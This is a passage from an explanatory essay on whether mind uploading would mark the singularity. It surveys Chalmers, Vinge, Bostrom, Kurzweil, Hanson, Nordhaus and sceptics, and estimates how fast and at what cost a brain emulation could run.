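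Another objection is that there may be no single quantity called intelligence for a machine to increase. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need one. It needs an ability that systems can use to create other systems with more of it, as programming may be, and increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others, such as skill at science. This makes the case for superhuman minds stronger, since it no longer depends on IQ or any other general score. But in his response to the commentaries, Chalmers wrote that greater-than-human intelligence on its own "falls short of a full singularity", because the singularity is the runaway growth that may follow.

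### Uploading as a way to keep up

After arguing that superintelligence is likely, Chalmers describes four possible futures for people. They could die out, live apart from the superior machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He introduces the uploading of particular people under the last, which he calls integration. Machines would almost certainly work enormously faster than biological brains, so anyone who wanted to be their equal would probably have to give up their biological brain.

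An upload with an ordinary human mind might match the machines for speed but would still be inferior to them in every other way, so Chalmers always speaks of uploading followed by enhancement. For people who are alive when it becomes possible, he recommends gradual uploading, in which devices replace the brain piece by piece. For those who have died, he suggests reconstruction by their descendants or the machines, using brain scans or other records. He treats the questions of whether the result would be conscious, or the same person, separately. For someone reconstructed this way, uploading would come long after the singularity and depend on it.

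Chalmers allowed for the opposite order, in which people create AI+ by enhancing uploads. He would have preferred this to building AI+ from scratch, because minds based on human ones would probably start with human values. But he thought it unrealistic to hold back other kinds of AI research until the uploads were ready.

### Anissimov's complaint

Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion and the hope of personal survival in separate parts of his paper. Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, complained that others had mixed the two. In a post titled *Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept*, which Danaylov quotes, he wrote that the original definition left out life extension, biotechnology, nanotechnology, flying cars and "human-driven progress".

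The last item on that list counts against uploads even more directly than the exclusion of life extension. If a million uploaded engineers with ordinary human minds transformed the economy, the progress would still be human-driven, because their ideas would be the sort people have always had, even though their brains ran on chips. By Anissimov's standard, Hanson's dawn would be an enormous event but not a singularity.

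The complaint is only partly right about the history. Ulam's sentence about von Neumann is older than Good's paper and does not mention superior minds. Anissimov wanted to protect Vinge's concept, which built on Good's.

A better defence of Anissimov is that mixing the ideas makes both harder to think about. Someone could believe in an intelligence explosion and still expect to die at eighty, or expect to live for centuries in a world where nobody gets any smarter. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who is sceptical about the singularity, raised a similar concern in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He called it unfortunate that life extension and transhumanism had become attached to the singularity, because they distracted people from asking whether machines could improve their own intelligence exponentially.

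In *Singularity Defined and Refined*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2013) argued that the meanings of words evolve and that Anissimov's appeal to "original documents" treated the singularity like scripture. Yet the same post defines the singularity as a colossal intelligence explosion and adds that it "is not about mind-uploading".

### A person run a thousand times faster

An upload might outperform every living person just by running faster, without any change to the scanned mind. Sped up 1,000 times, it would experience a year in under nine hours of outside time. It is not obvious whether that would make it a superintelligence.

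Vinge expected uploads to have only weak superhumanity, but he took the advantage of speed seriously. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would almost certainly find a way out. But he thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. A dog sped up a thousand times would live those thousand years in one.

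Walsh turned the remark into an argument against expecting a singularity from faster computers. A faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, he wrote, so speed alone does not bring intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is far more sympathetic to the singularity but holds much the same view of speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, as dogs are than worms. Chalmers assumes something similar at the start: an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence.

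In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) disputes the dog example. He points out that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of chess lessons, so nobody knows what it might learn. He also notes that IQ tests are mostly timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. Neither reply is very strong. Yampolskiy concedes that language and some other abilities may depend on brain structures that dogs largely lack, although he thinks brains are more adaptable than this suggests. Extra time on an IQ test helps only with questions the person could eventually answer.

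A better reply is to accept the point about dogs but deny that it applies to people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) briefly makes this reply, saying that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the fast-dog argument. An emulated human would start with language, writing and arithmetic, and could learn from books and build on what it learned. Speeding it up would speed up its existing abilities, including the ability to do science.

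For example, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), a defence of Good's argument by AI researchers, claims that scientists thinking a thousand times faster than people could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a single day. Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, so at that speed it would take a little over three days. The point still holds, and a dog would not get there even in three million years. The harder problem is that some research has to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of a silicon crystal. The paper suggests that a clever enough experimenter might find a way round some of these delays.

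Yampolskiy, discussing whether the human level is special, also mentions a theoretical reason to think that people differ from dogs in this respect. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out, step by step, any calculation that a computer can. So in principle a fast enough human could work through a superintelligent program by hand and get the same answers. In practice this is not much help. At one step per second, a person would take about 32,000 years to work through a program of a trillion steps, and someone a thousand times faster would still need 32 years. A superintelligent program would probably need vastly more steps than that, and the person carrying them out would not have to understand any of them.

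How much a speed-up achieves would also depend on whose brain is sped up. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person suggests that some discoveries may be out of reach for most people, however long they live and however much they learn. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind, one that is human but faster, to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at his million-fold speed-up that would still be tens of thousands of years of experience.

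### Bostrom's three forms, and which uploads would count

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom allows for three forms of superintelligence, so he does not have to choose between speed and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The three forms do different tasks well, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

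By this classification, a human mind run a thousand times faster is a superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a system that does what a "typical" human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's 1997 definition was stricter, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A fast upload of a typical person would meet the newer definition but might well fail Bostrom's, which is closer to what Good and Chalmers had in mind.

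Applied to uploads, the three writers' terms give these results:

| Kind of upload | Vinge | Chalmers | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, at normal speed | Not superhuman | AI | Not a superintelligence |
| Unmodified, a thousand times faster | Weakly superhuman | AI, since speed adds no intelligence | Speed superintelligence |
| A large, well-organised group of copies | Superhuman if it becomes one greater mind | A possible help towards AI+ | Collective superintelligence, if it far outperforms existing minds and groups |
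| Modified to be far more intelligent | Strongly superhuman | AI+, or AI++ if it goes far enough | Quality superintelligence |

Copies are the most doubtful case of superhuman intelligence. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but he finds no clear relation between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is. A thousand copies of one engineer would certainly get more done than the engineer, but they might share the same blind spots, which would make them a poor candidate for a greater mind.

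Hutter considers a world in which human intelligence is already close to the maximum, so that superior minds could differ from us only in speed and in the information they had. People outside could record what those minds did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. The same should be true of an unmodified upload running faster than a human brain. We could not follow its thoughts as they happened, but a patient historian could follow them from a recording. If the singularity is the point beyond which human understanding fails, a fast upload does not reach it, although events might move so quickly that people would find the difference hard to notice at the time.

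If superhuman intelligence marks the singularity, even an upload that keeps all of a person's memories does not count until someone modifies its mind enough to make it smarter than any human. It would then count for the same reason as an AI that was not copied from a brain. On Chalmers's account, even that only begins the intelligence explosion. Fast or numerous uploads could still bring about the singularity if they designed the first smarter mind.

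## The case that faster growth marks it, and the case against any marker

Uploads could transform the world by doing ordinary work in enormous quantities, even if they never designed a smarter mind. Writers who define the singularity by the pace of technological or economic change would count that as one. Kurzweil and Hanson both define it this way, but Kurzweil sees one smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, while Hanson sees long stretches of steady growth with sudden jumps between them.

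### Kurzweil's curve and his dates

Kurzweil derives the singularity from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools speed up the making of even better ones. Success also attracts money for more research. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning change in fundamental technical approaches, was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth.

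Kurzweil's evidence includes graphs in which the time between milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, keeps shrinking. People tend to remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so a list of milestones might show this pattern even if nothing had accelerated. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, but this doesn't remove the bias because modern authors compiled all fifteen.

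A bigger problem for any marker is that the growth curve has no distinct point where growth takes off. Kurzweil writes of "the knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, but its position depends on how the graph is drawn. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line with no knee. Kurzweil concedes that growth would stay finite and would look like a break only to people with unenhanced minds.

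He therefore needs some other way to choose a date. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed his reasoning and found that he mostly extended the trend in computing power and guessed how much would be enough to disrupt society. He calculated, without reference to uploading, that the machine intelligence built in 2045 alone would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

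Kurzweil dates uploading separately from the singularity. In 2005 he thought that copying a particular person might take a thousand times more computing power than imitating a human brain in general, and he expected the technology by about 2040, five years before the singularity. According to the Live Forever Club's list of the main points of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will copy a living person's memories and personality in the early 2040s. He still expects the singularity in 2045.

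A gap of a few years means little in a forecast of this kind. Kurzweil's description of the singularity is better evidence that he doesn't equate it with uploading. Penguin, which published the 2024 book in Britain, summarises his singularity as connecting brains directly with AI and "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". The Publishers Weekly review describes the transfer of memories and personality to a digital medium as a further possibility that such a merger might bring. In a talk that a transhumanist journal printed, Kurzweil (2007) said that nobody in 2045 would be trying to upload "a fully biological human", because people would already have changed, and uploading would mean moving a mind that was already mostly artificial.

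### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) over two million years. He found three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, in which the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years.

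| Growth mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 (compared with brain growth) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 |

If the next jump is as large as one of the last two, the economy's doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to 9 or 16 days. The first figure comes from dividing by 246, the ratio of hunting's doubling time to farming's, and the second from dividing by 144, the ratio of farming's to industry's. Even with a 16-day doubling time, the economy would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year, so it would presumably hit physical limits very soon. Hanson thought that any growth mode even approaching such speeds would reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

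The result looks more precise than it is. Hanson joined the modes with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new parts of the economy, each growing at its own steady rate. If a is 1, the formula adds them. A larger a makes the switch from old to new more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. But when Hanson added the growth modes instead, he needed a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, and got an industrial doubling time of 15 years. Extrapolating in the same way then gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent.

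*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, starts from a current doubling time of 15 years and a 60- to 250-fold jump in the growth rate, and predicts a new doubling time of between a week and a month. Those inputs give about three weeks to three months. The longer estimate would still be astonishing, but the discrepancy shows how much the prediction depends on whether the present economy is taken to double every 6 years or every 15.

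The ancient data are thin too. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two estimates of human population from genetic studies, and he treated population as a measure of output because most people lived near subsistence. Two or three past jumps are also very few to generalise from. In the May version of the paper, Hanson wrote that it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely. By December 2000 he had revised the paper and wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

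The model's forecast has also been wrong so far. It implied that the industrial mode would fully take over around 2020, after which the economy should approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. World growth is still around 3 per cent, which means doubling in a little over twenty years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the history of economic output, lists successive doubling times since the year 0, which fall from 1,000 years to 15, for the doubling that ended in 1975, and then lengthen to 20 years or more. Hanson's own check had already shown this weakness. When he used only data up to 1900, the model gave nearly the same industrial doubling time but put the takeover in 2060 instead of 2020.

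AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also reaches a mixed verdict. It finds that the long-run pattern supports the possibility of radical acceleration, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that pattern. This slowdown doesn't prove that the acceleration has ended. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that each earlier slowdown ended with a burst of innovation.

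### What uploading would have to do

On the growth view, uploading would mark the singularity only if it raised the growth rate of the whole economy and kept it high. Suppose uploads added 10 per cent to the workforce and their number stayed the same after that. Labour earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so in a standard economic model output would rise by 6 or 7 per cent and then grow at its old rate. Growth would stay high only if the number of uploads, or the amount each produced, kept rising quickly.

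Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that people's impatience normally limits investment, since savers want a reward for waiting. In a fast-growth mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. A technology that brings on the fast mode must therefore raise the rate of return enormously. An upload that costs $1 million to set up and earns $50,000 a year after expenses returns 5 per cent, which makes it an ordinary investment. If the set-up cost fell to $50,000, the upload would pay for itself in a year, and its owner could buy another.

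The cause of the next growth mode would also have to affect nearly the whole economy. Hanson argued in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would not do this, because it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under 10 per cent of the American economy. Human time and attention are scarce in every industry. Uploading could supply more of both, which makes it a serious candidate, though human-level AI is an equally good one.

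A jump of this kind would be fairly easy to date, at least afterwards. Hanson simulated a transition that first became noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate rose 6 per cent above its previous value. By 2047 the simulated economy had grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BC to 2040.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, looked for signs that such a change was coming. He set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles the economy in under four years.

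His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. The outcome depends on their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one with the other when prices change. If it is below 1, cheaper computers take a shrinking share of spending, and slow-growing labour limits growth. With an elasticity above 1, information capital takes a growing share until the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more of itself. Growth then speeds up without limit, even though the technology improves at a constant rate. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10 per cent more productive each year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, though labour's share of income falls towards zero.

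Nordhaus checked American data, most of it ending around 2015, for six signs of this process.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, too close to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
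| Capital growing ever faster than output | Overall ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property such as software | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains that statistics miss | Some undercounting, but no broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

He concluded that the singularity was not near, and Nordhaus (2021) published the study in an economics journal with the same conclusion.

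Later figures haven't overturned Nordhaus's conclusion. American labour productivity has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, faster than in the 2010s but ordinary by post-war standards. Capital's share has kept rising. By late 2025 labour's share of output in American non-farm businesses had fallen to about 54 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving about 46 per cent for capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share reaches 80 per cent, which at his rate of increase would still take until the end of this century. The test of information capital probably looks stronger now than it did to him, because companies have spent so heavily on data centres.

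These tests suit a singularity that builds up gradually from existing trends. Hanson observed in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model although the rate of innovation never changes. A working upload, however, would be information capital that could replace a worker almost completely, so the elasticity could rise sharply within a few years, and no measurement from 2015 would have predicted it. Nordhaus wrote that AI could bring the singularity only if it covered all human activities, and his examples included laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates. An upload with a good robot body could do all three. His tests would probably detect a jump in growth once it was under way, but they give little warning of one caused by an invention.

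### Doubts about runaway growth

Long-run growth curves have a poor record as predictions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Von Foerster's team and later modellers knew that the trend would have to break first. Sceptics agree, but object that the curve doesn't show what will break the trend, or when.

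The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that complexity and technology grow along an S-curve, as many natural populations do. Sandberg's survey gives the usual equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, K is its maximum and r is a rate constant. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows. When X is a hundredth of K, the curve grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, so nobody could tell the two apart in the early stages. Kurzweil used Modis's list of 28 milestones as evidence of continuing acceleration, while Modis took the same history to mean that change was near its fastest.

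Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves, but he replies that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That pattern in computing doesn't show that there will always be a successor. If Modis is right, uploading might be one more S-curve that keeps progress going for a while, and it would mark nothing special unless it came at the midpoint of the overall curve.

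The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't supplied the evidence it needs. Good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up a whole process. If a tenth of the work of designing a better machine can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, no matter how fast the rest becomes. Physical limits will eventually stop improvements in hardware. And enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady, incremental gains in what machines can do.

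The figure about chips can support either side. Chip density did keep doubling, because the industry kept hiring. If machines can do the research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than any industry can hire people. The outcome then depends on whether that number grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI software may pass this test, because doubling the total research effort probably more than doubles the software's efficiency. The rapid progress of AI since Thorstad wrote also counts against an early plateau. But spending on chips grew enormously over the same period, so the progress doesn't prove there is a feedback loop.

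Thorstad's argument is a weaker objection to Hanson's view than to Good's, because Hanson's forecast doesn't require a mind smarter than a human one. Slow steps are still a problem for Hanson, because factories, mines and laboratories have them too.

The novelist Charles Stross, whose *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through a singularity, came to doubt that one would happen. In the blog post *Three Arguments Against the Singularity* (2011), he wrote that people want machines that do as they are told, so few would have a reason to build one with desires of its own. This argument applies even more strongly to uploads, which would have all the motives of the person scanned, but it isn't decisive, since employers already hire people with desires of their own. Stross didn't think uploading obviously impossible, but he expected a religious fight over it much fiercer than the abortion debate.

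Some sceptics object mainly to the timetable. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AIs and uploaded brains within a century. He thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that it did not excuse neglecting war, poverty and disease.

### Doing without the word

Other critics may accept every forecast and still reject the label. Sandberg noted that some critics wanted to avoid the term because its meanings were so confused, and that others dismissed the whole subject because they took "singularity" to mean a mathematical infinity. Bostrom similarly complained in *Superintelligence* that the word had picked up too many senses and an almost religious aura, and he used narrower terms such as "intelligence explosion" instead.

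Giving up the word "singularity" is a good policy for anyone making a forecast. "Uploads will do a tenth of paid work by 2060" could turn out clearly false, whereas a forecaster who says "Uploading will bring the singularity by 2060" could choose a definition afterwards that made it true. But giving up the word would still leave the question of whether one change in the coming century will matter so much more than the others that historians will date things from it. Farming and industry mattered that much, and neither has an agreed starting date.

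### Claims that it has already begun

In an imaginary conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, a woman called Molly asks how she will know when the singularity is upon her. Kurzweil jokes that it will be coming when she has a million emails in her inbox. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that the world was already "in the early stages of this transition".

Altman made a similar claim in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge used the event horizon of a black hole as an image for the limit of prediction, but Altman went on to predict systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots able to do tasks in the real world in 2027. His reasons for thinking the takeoff had started were closer to Good's idea. AI was already helping researchers to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive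 self-improvement", and he thought digital superintelligence was close. He also used Kurzweil's picture of a single smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He expected some people to connect their brains to computers, but uploading wasn't part of his account.

In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to the founder of an AI company, who had finished more coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk did not define the term. The context suggests he meant accelerating change, based on one programmer's output.

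When Altman declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, the world economy was still growing at an ordinary pace, so the claim was false by both Hanson's and Nordhaus's standards. It is harder to judge by the standard of Altman's 2025 essay, because if progress follows one smooth curve, no particular event marks the start of the singularity, and claiming it has begun is hard to distinguish from claiming that AI is improving very fast.

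## How fast an uploaded mind could run

Uploads that thought at ordinary human speed could still change the economy through their numbers, but the more dramatic forecasts also assume they would think much faster than people. Physics seems to allow an enormous speed-up, but the fastest brain simulation so far covers about a millionth of a human brain, and simulations of human size have run far slower than a real brain.

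### The physical ceiling

Hanson argues from signal speeds in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. If a mind's speed depends mainly on how long its signals take to travel, an emulation on hardware the size of a brain could run between one million and 300 million times faster than the original.

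The low figure comes from the fastest nerve fibres and the high figure from the slowest. An emulation has to speed up every signal by the same factor, or signals would arrive out of order, so the fastest fibres limit a brain-sized computer to close to one million times the brain's speed. Hanson gets a similar figure from neuron reaction times. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits can switch more than ten billion times in that time. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of those cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain.

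Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range of speeds. A brain's neurons all work at once, so an engineer can divide them among twice as many processors and finish the same work in half the time. The computer then costs twice as much per hour, but the upload also experiences twice as much in that hour. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost stays proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed, and he notes that expensive energy or cooling could lower it.

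Energy alone puts a million-fold speed-up out of reach today. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of about 13 billionths of a joule for delivering one signal to one synapse, close to the lowest figure reported. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If each received one signal a second, emulating the brain at normal speed on such hardware would take a little over two megawatts, while the brain uses about 20 watts. At a million times normal speed, one mind would need more than half of the world's electricity generation. All of that energy would turn into heat in a machine that had to stay as small as a brain to keep signal delays short.

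Real computers are much bigger than brains. A data-centre hall 150 metres long is about a thousand times as long as a brain, so a signal takes about a thousand times as long to cross it as to cross a brain-sized computer. That lowers the maximum speedup from roughly a million times to roughly a thousand, before counting any delay in the switches that pass messages between machines.

### Hanson's 7-millimetre people

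The 7-millimetre-tall uploads in Hanson's 1994 essay would run about 260 times faster than normal, far below the upper limit. Because their bodies would be about 260 times shorter than a person's, their limbs could move back and forth about 260 times faster, and their minds would have to speed up by the same factor to keep pace. The skull would have room for less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre of computer. Hanson calculated that a fast enough computer would fit and would use about 16 watts.

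One estimate assumes that running a brain model at normal speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build computers from molecule-sized moving parts, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Nobody has built such a computer. With the energy use that Schöfmann and colleagues measured, a mind running at 260 times real time would need about 580 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

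Hanson's estimate of the computing required also looks low. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026), an essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. That is 10,000 times Hanson's figure for processing and roughly 8 to 24 times his figure for memory. If Schons is right, Hanson's tiny computer would run a mind at about a fortieth of normal speed. More efficient software might make up some of the difference, but probably not all.

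### What people have run so far

The best-known human-scale brain simulation comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes a model of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). When the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute. At about 30 times a second it took 119 seconds, because the computer had more signals to deliver. The usually quoted speed, 1/120 of real time, is therefore the slowest result. Most estimates of real cortical firing rates are below 7 times a second, so 1/65 is probably the fairer figure. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours to compute at 1/120 speed.

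The simulated brain was also much simpler than a real one. Lu and colleagues scanned a co-author's head with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and used the scan to estimate how likely neurons in one small block of tissue were to connect to neurons in another. Each block of cortex contained more than 800,000 simulated neurons, so the scan could not show individual connections. The neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, at most a fifth as many as real neurons have, and the synapses did not change through learning. The team adjusted the model until it closely reproduced the blood-flow signals from the scanned brain, but a model could do that without being able to remember or think. A faithful emulation would require much more computation. Lu and colleagues estimated that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware.

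*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. In the main stage of the largest run, which used 18,432 machines, the calculations took 48 or 49 minutes, and communication between machines added more time. The paper reports how efficiently the software used the computer but not how fast the simulation ran compared with a real brain, so the run does not replace the Fudan figures as a speed record.

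The software can simulate that many synapses without storing them in memory. Each time a neuron fires, the software recreates its connections from a formula that always gives the same random numbers. In tests this cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the usual amount. The method works only because the connections are random and never change. An upload's connections would hold the person's memories, so the computer would have to store and update every connection.

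More realistic neurons also take much more computing power to simulate. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, which modelled 9 million neurons in biophysical detail on 145,728 machines of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is about 62 neurons per machine, compared with about 25 million simple neurons per machine in the Fudan team's simulation. The computers are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is so large that a human-sized simulation with detailed neurons is probably a long way off.

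A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is preparing another large simulation. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that it would have 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, commented that people can make simulations "of the size of a brain" but not simulations of the brain.

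Schöfmann and colleagues, also at Jülich, set the speed record in October 2026 with a much smaller model. They ran a standard test circuit at 22.7 times real time on four AI chips made by Graphcore. The circuit represents a square millimetre of cortex and has about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. A specialised machine reached real time on the same circuit in 2019, and a cluster of 35 programmable chips reached 20 times real time in 2023. Researchers hope to reach 100 times real time, which would let them study learning over days of brain time.

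### Why adding chips does not always help

Simple neurons need very little arithmetic, so updating them took less time than any other part of the record-breaking run. Delivering signals to synapses took the most. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and before each new step the chips have to exchange lists of the neurons that have fired. At 22.7 times real time, a step lasts about 4.4 millionths of a second. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the speed dropped to 15.6 times real time at best. Each chip had less to compute, but more of the data had to travel between chips.

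Larger simulations have the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips, not raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains. The LineShine run sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of the machines' theoretical maximum.

A computer can avoid part of the delay by sending signals in the background while it calculates. Real nerve signals are slow, so a signal from one side of the brain may not be due at the other side for many steps. When Feng and colleagues used this method to simulate a whole brain, using four times as many machines made the simulation almost four times faster. The gains were smaller when they simulated half a brain on the full set of machines, because the calculation no longer took long enough to cover the communication. Running an emulation faster also leaves less time to send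 each signal, since a nerve delay of 10 milliseconds lasts only 0.1 milliseconds at 100 times real time.

Specialised hardware may be faster. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has analogue circuits that physically imitate neurons and run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. But each chip has only about 131,000 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that even the test circuit would need more than 2,000 of these chips. A human brain would need over a billion.

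### The price of one emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an emulation could run at up to about 5 times real time. One emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of GPU that Nvidia makes for AI, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent. The full derivation is in an appendix, and the author notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices.

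The calculation starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' scenario of 86 billion fairly detailed neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating all of them 10,000 times for each second of brain time takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 98 per cent of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain simulation needs, so the processing alone would take about 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second is more demanding and raises the total to between 400,000 and a million chips.

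Most synapse updates would be unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and in more than 99.9 per cent of updates no signal has reached the synapse. The author therefore assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating then how it has changed in the meantime. Allowing for overheads, this would cut the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50. Storing numbers less precisely would halve the processing again, while adding long-term learning, which the original scenario left out, would roughly double it. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic.

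Memory is the remaining problem. The synapse data would fill about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it takes a little over 40,000 chips. The lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 chips assume that the software can delete the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a realistic brain model would still work properly without them. Deleting them might do little harm to a generic emulation built to do a job, but in an upload it could remove some of the memories that make it a particular person.

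The same hardware limits the speed. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 millionths of a second to compute one step. At 5 times real time, each step must finish within 20 millionths of a second, which leaves some time for communication. At 10 times real time, the limit is 10 millionths, which is too short even for the arithmetic. Extra chips would shorten the arithmetic, but they would raise the price and have more data to exchange. Beyond 100 times real time, a step would have to finish in less time than a message takes to travel between two machines.

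These figures are optimistic compared with measured results. The Fudan team simulated simpler neurons with fewer synapses on a similar number of older chips, and its simulation still ran more than 300 times slower than the estimate allows. Better chips and software would close some of that gap. The author is least certain about communication between chips, because published tests of this kind of software cover only networks small enough for a single GPU.

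### One year of experience

A speed-up is easier to picture as the outside time that a year of experience would take.

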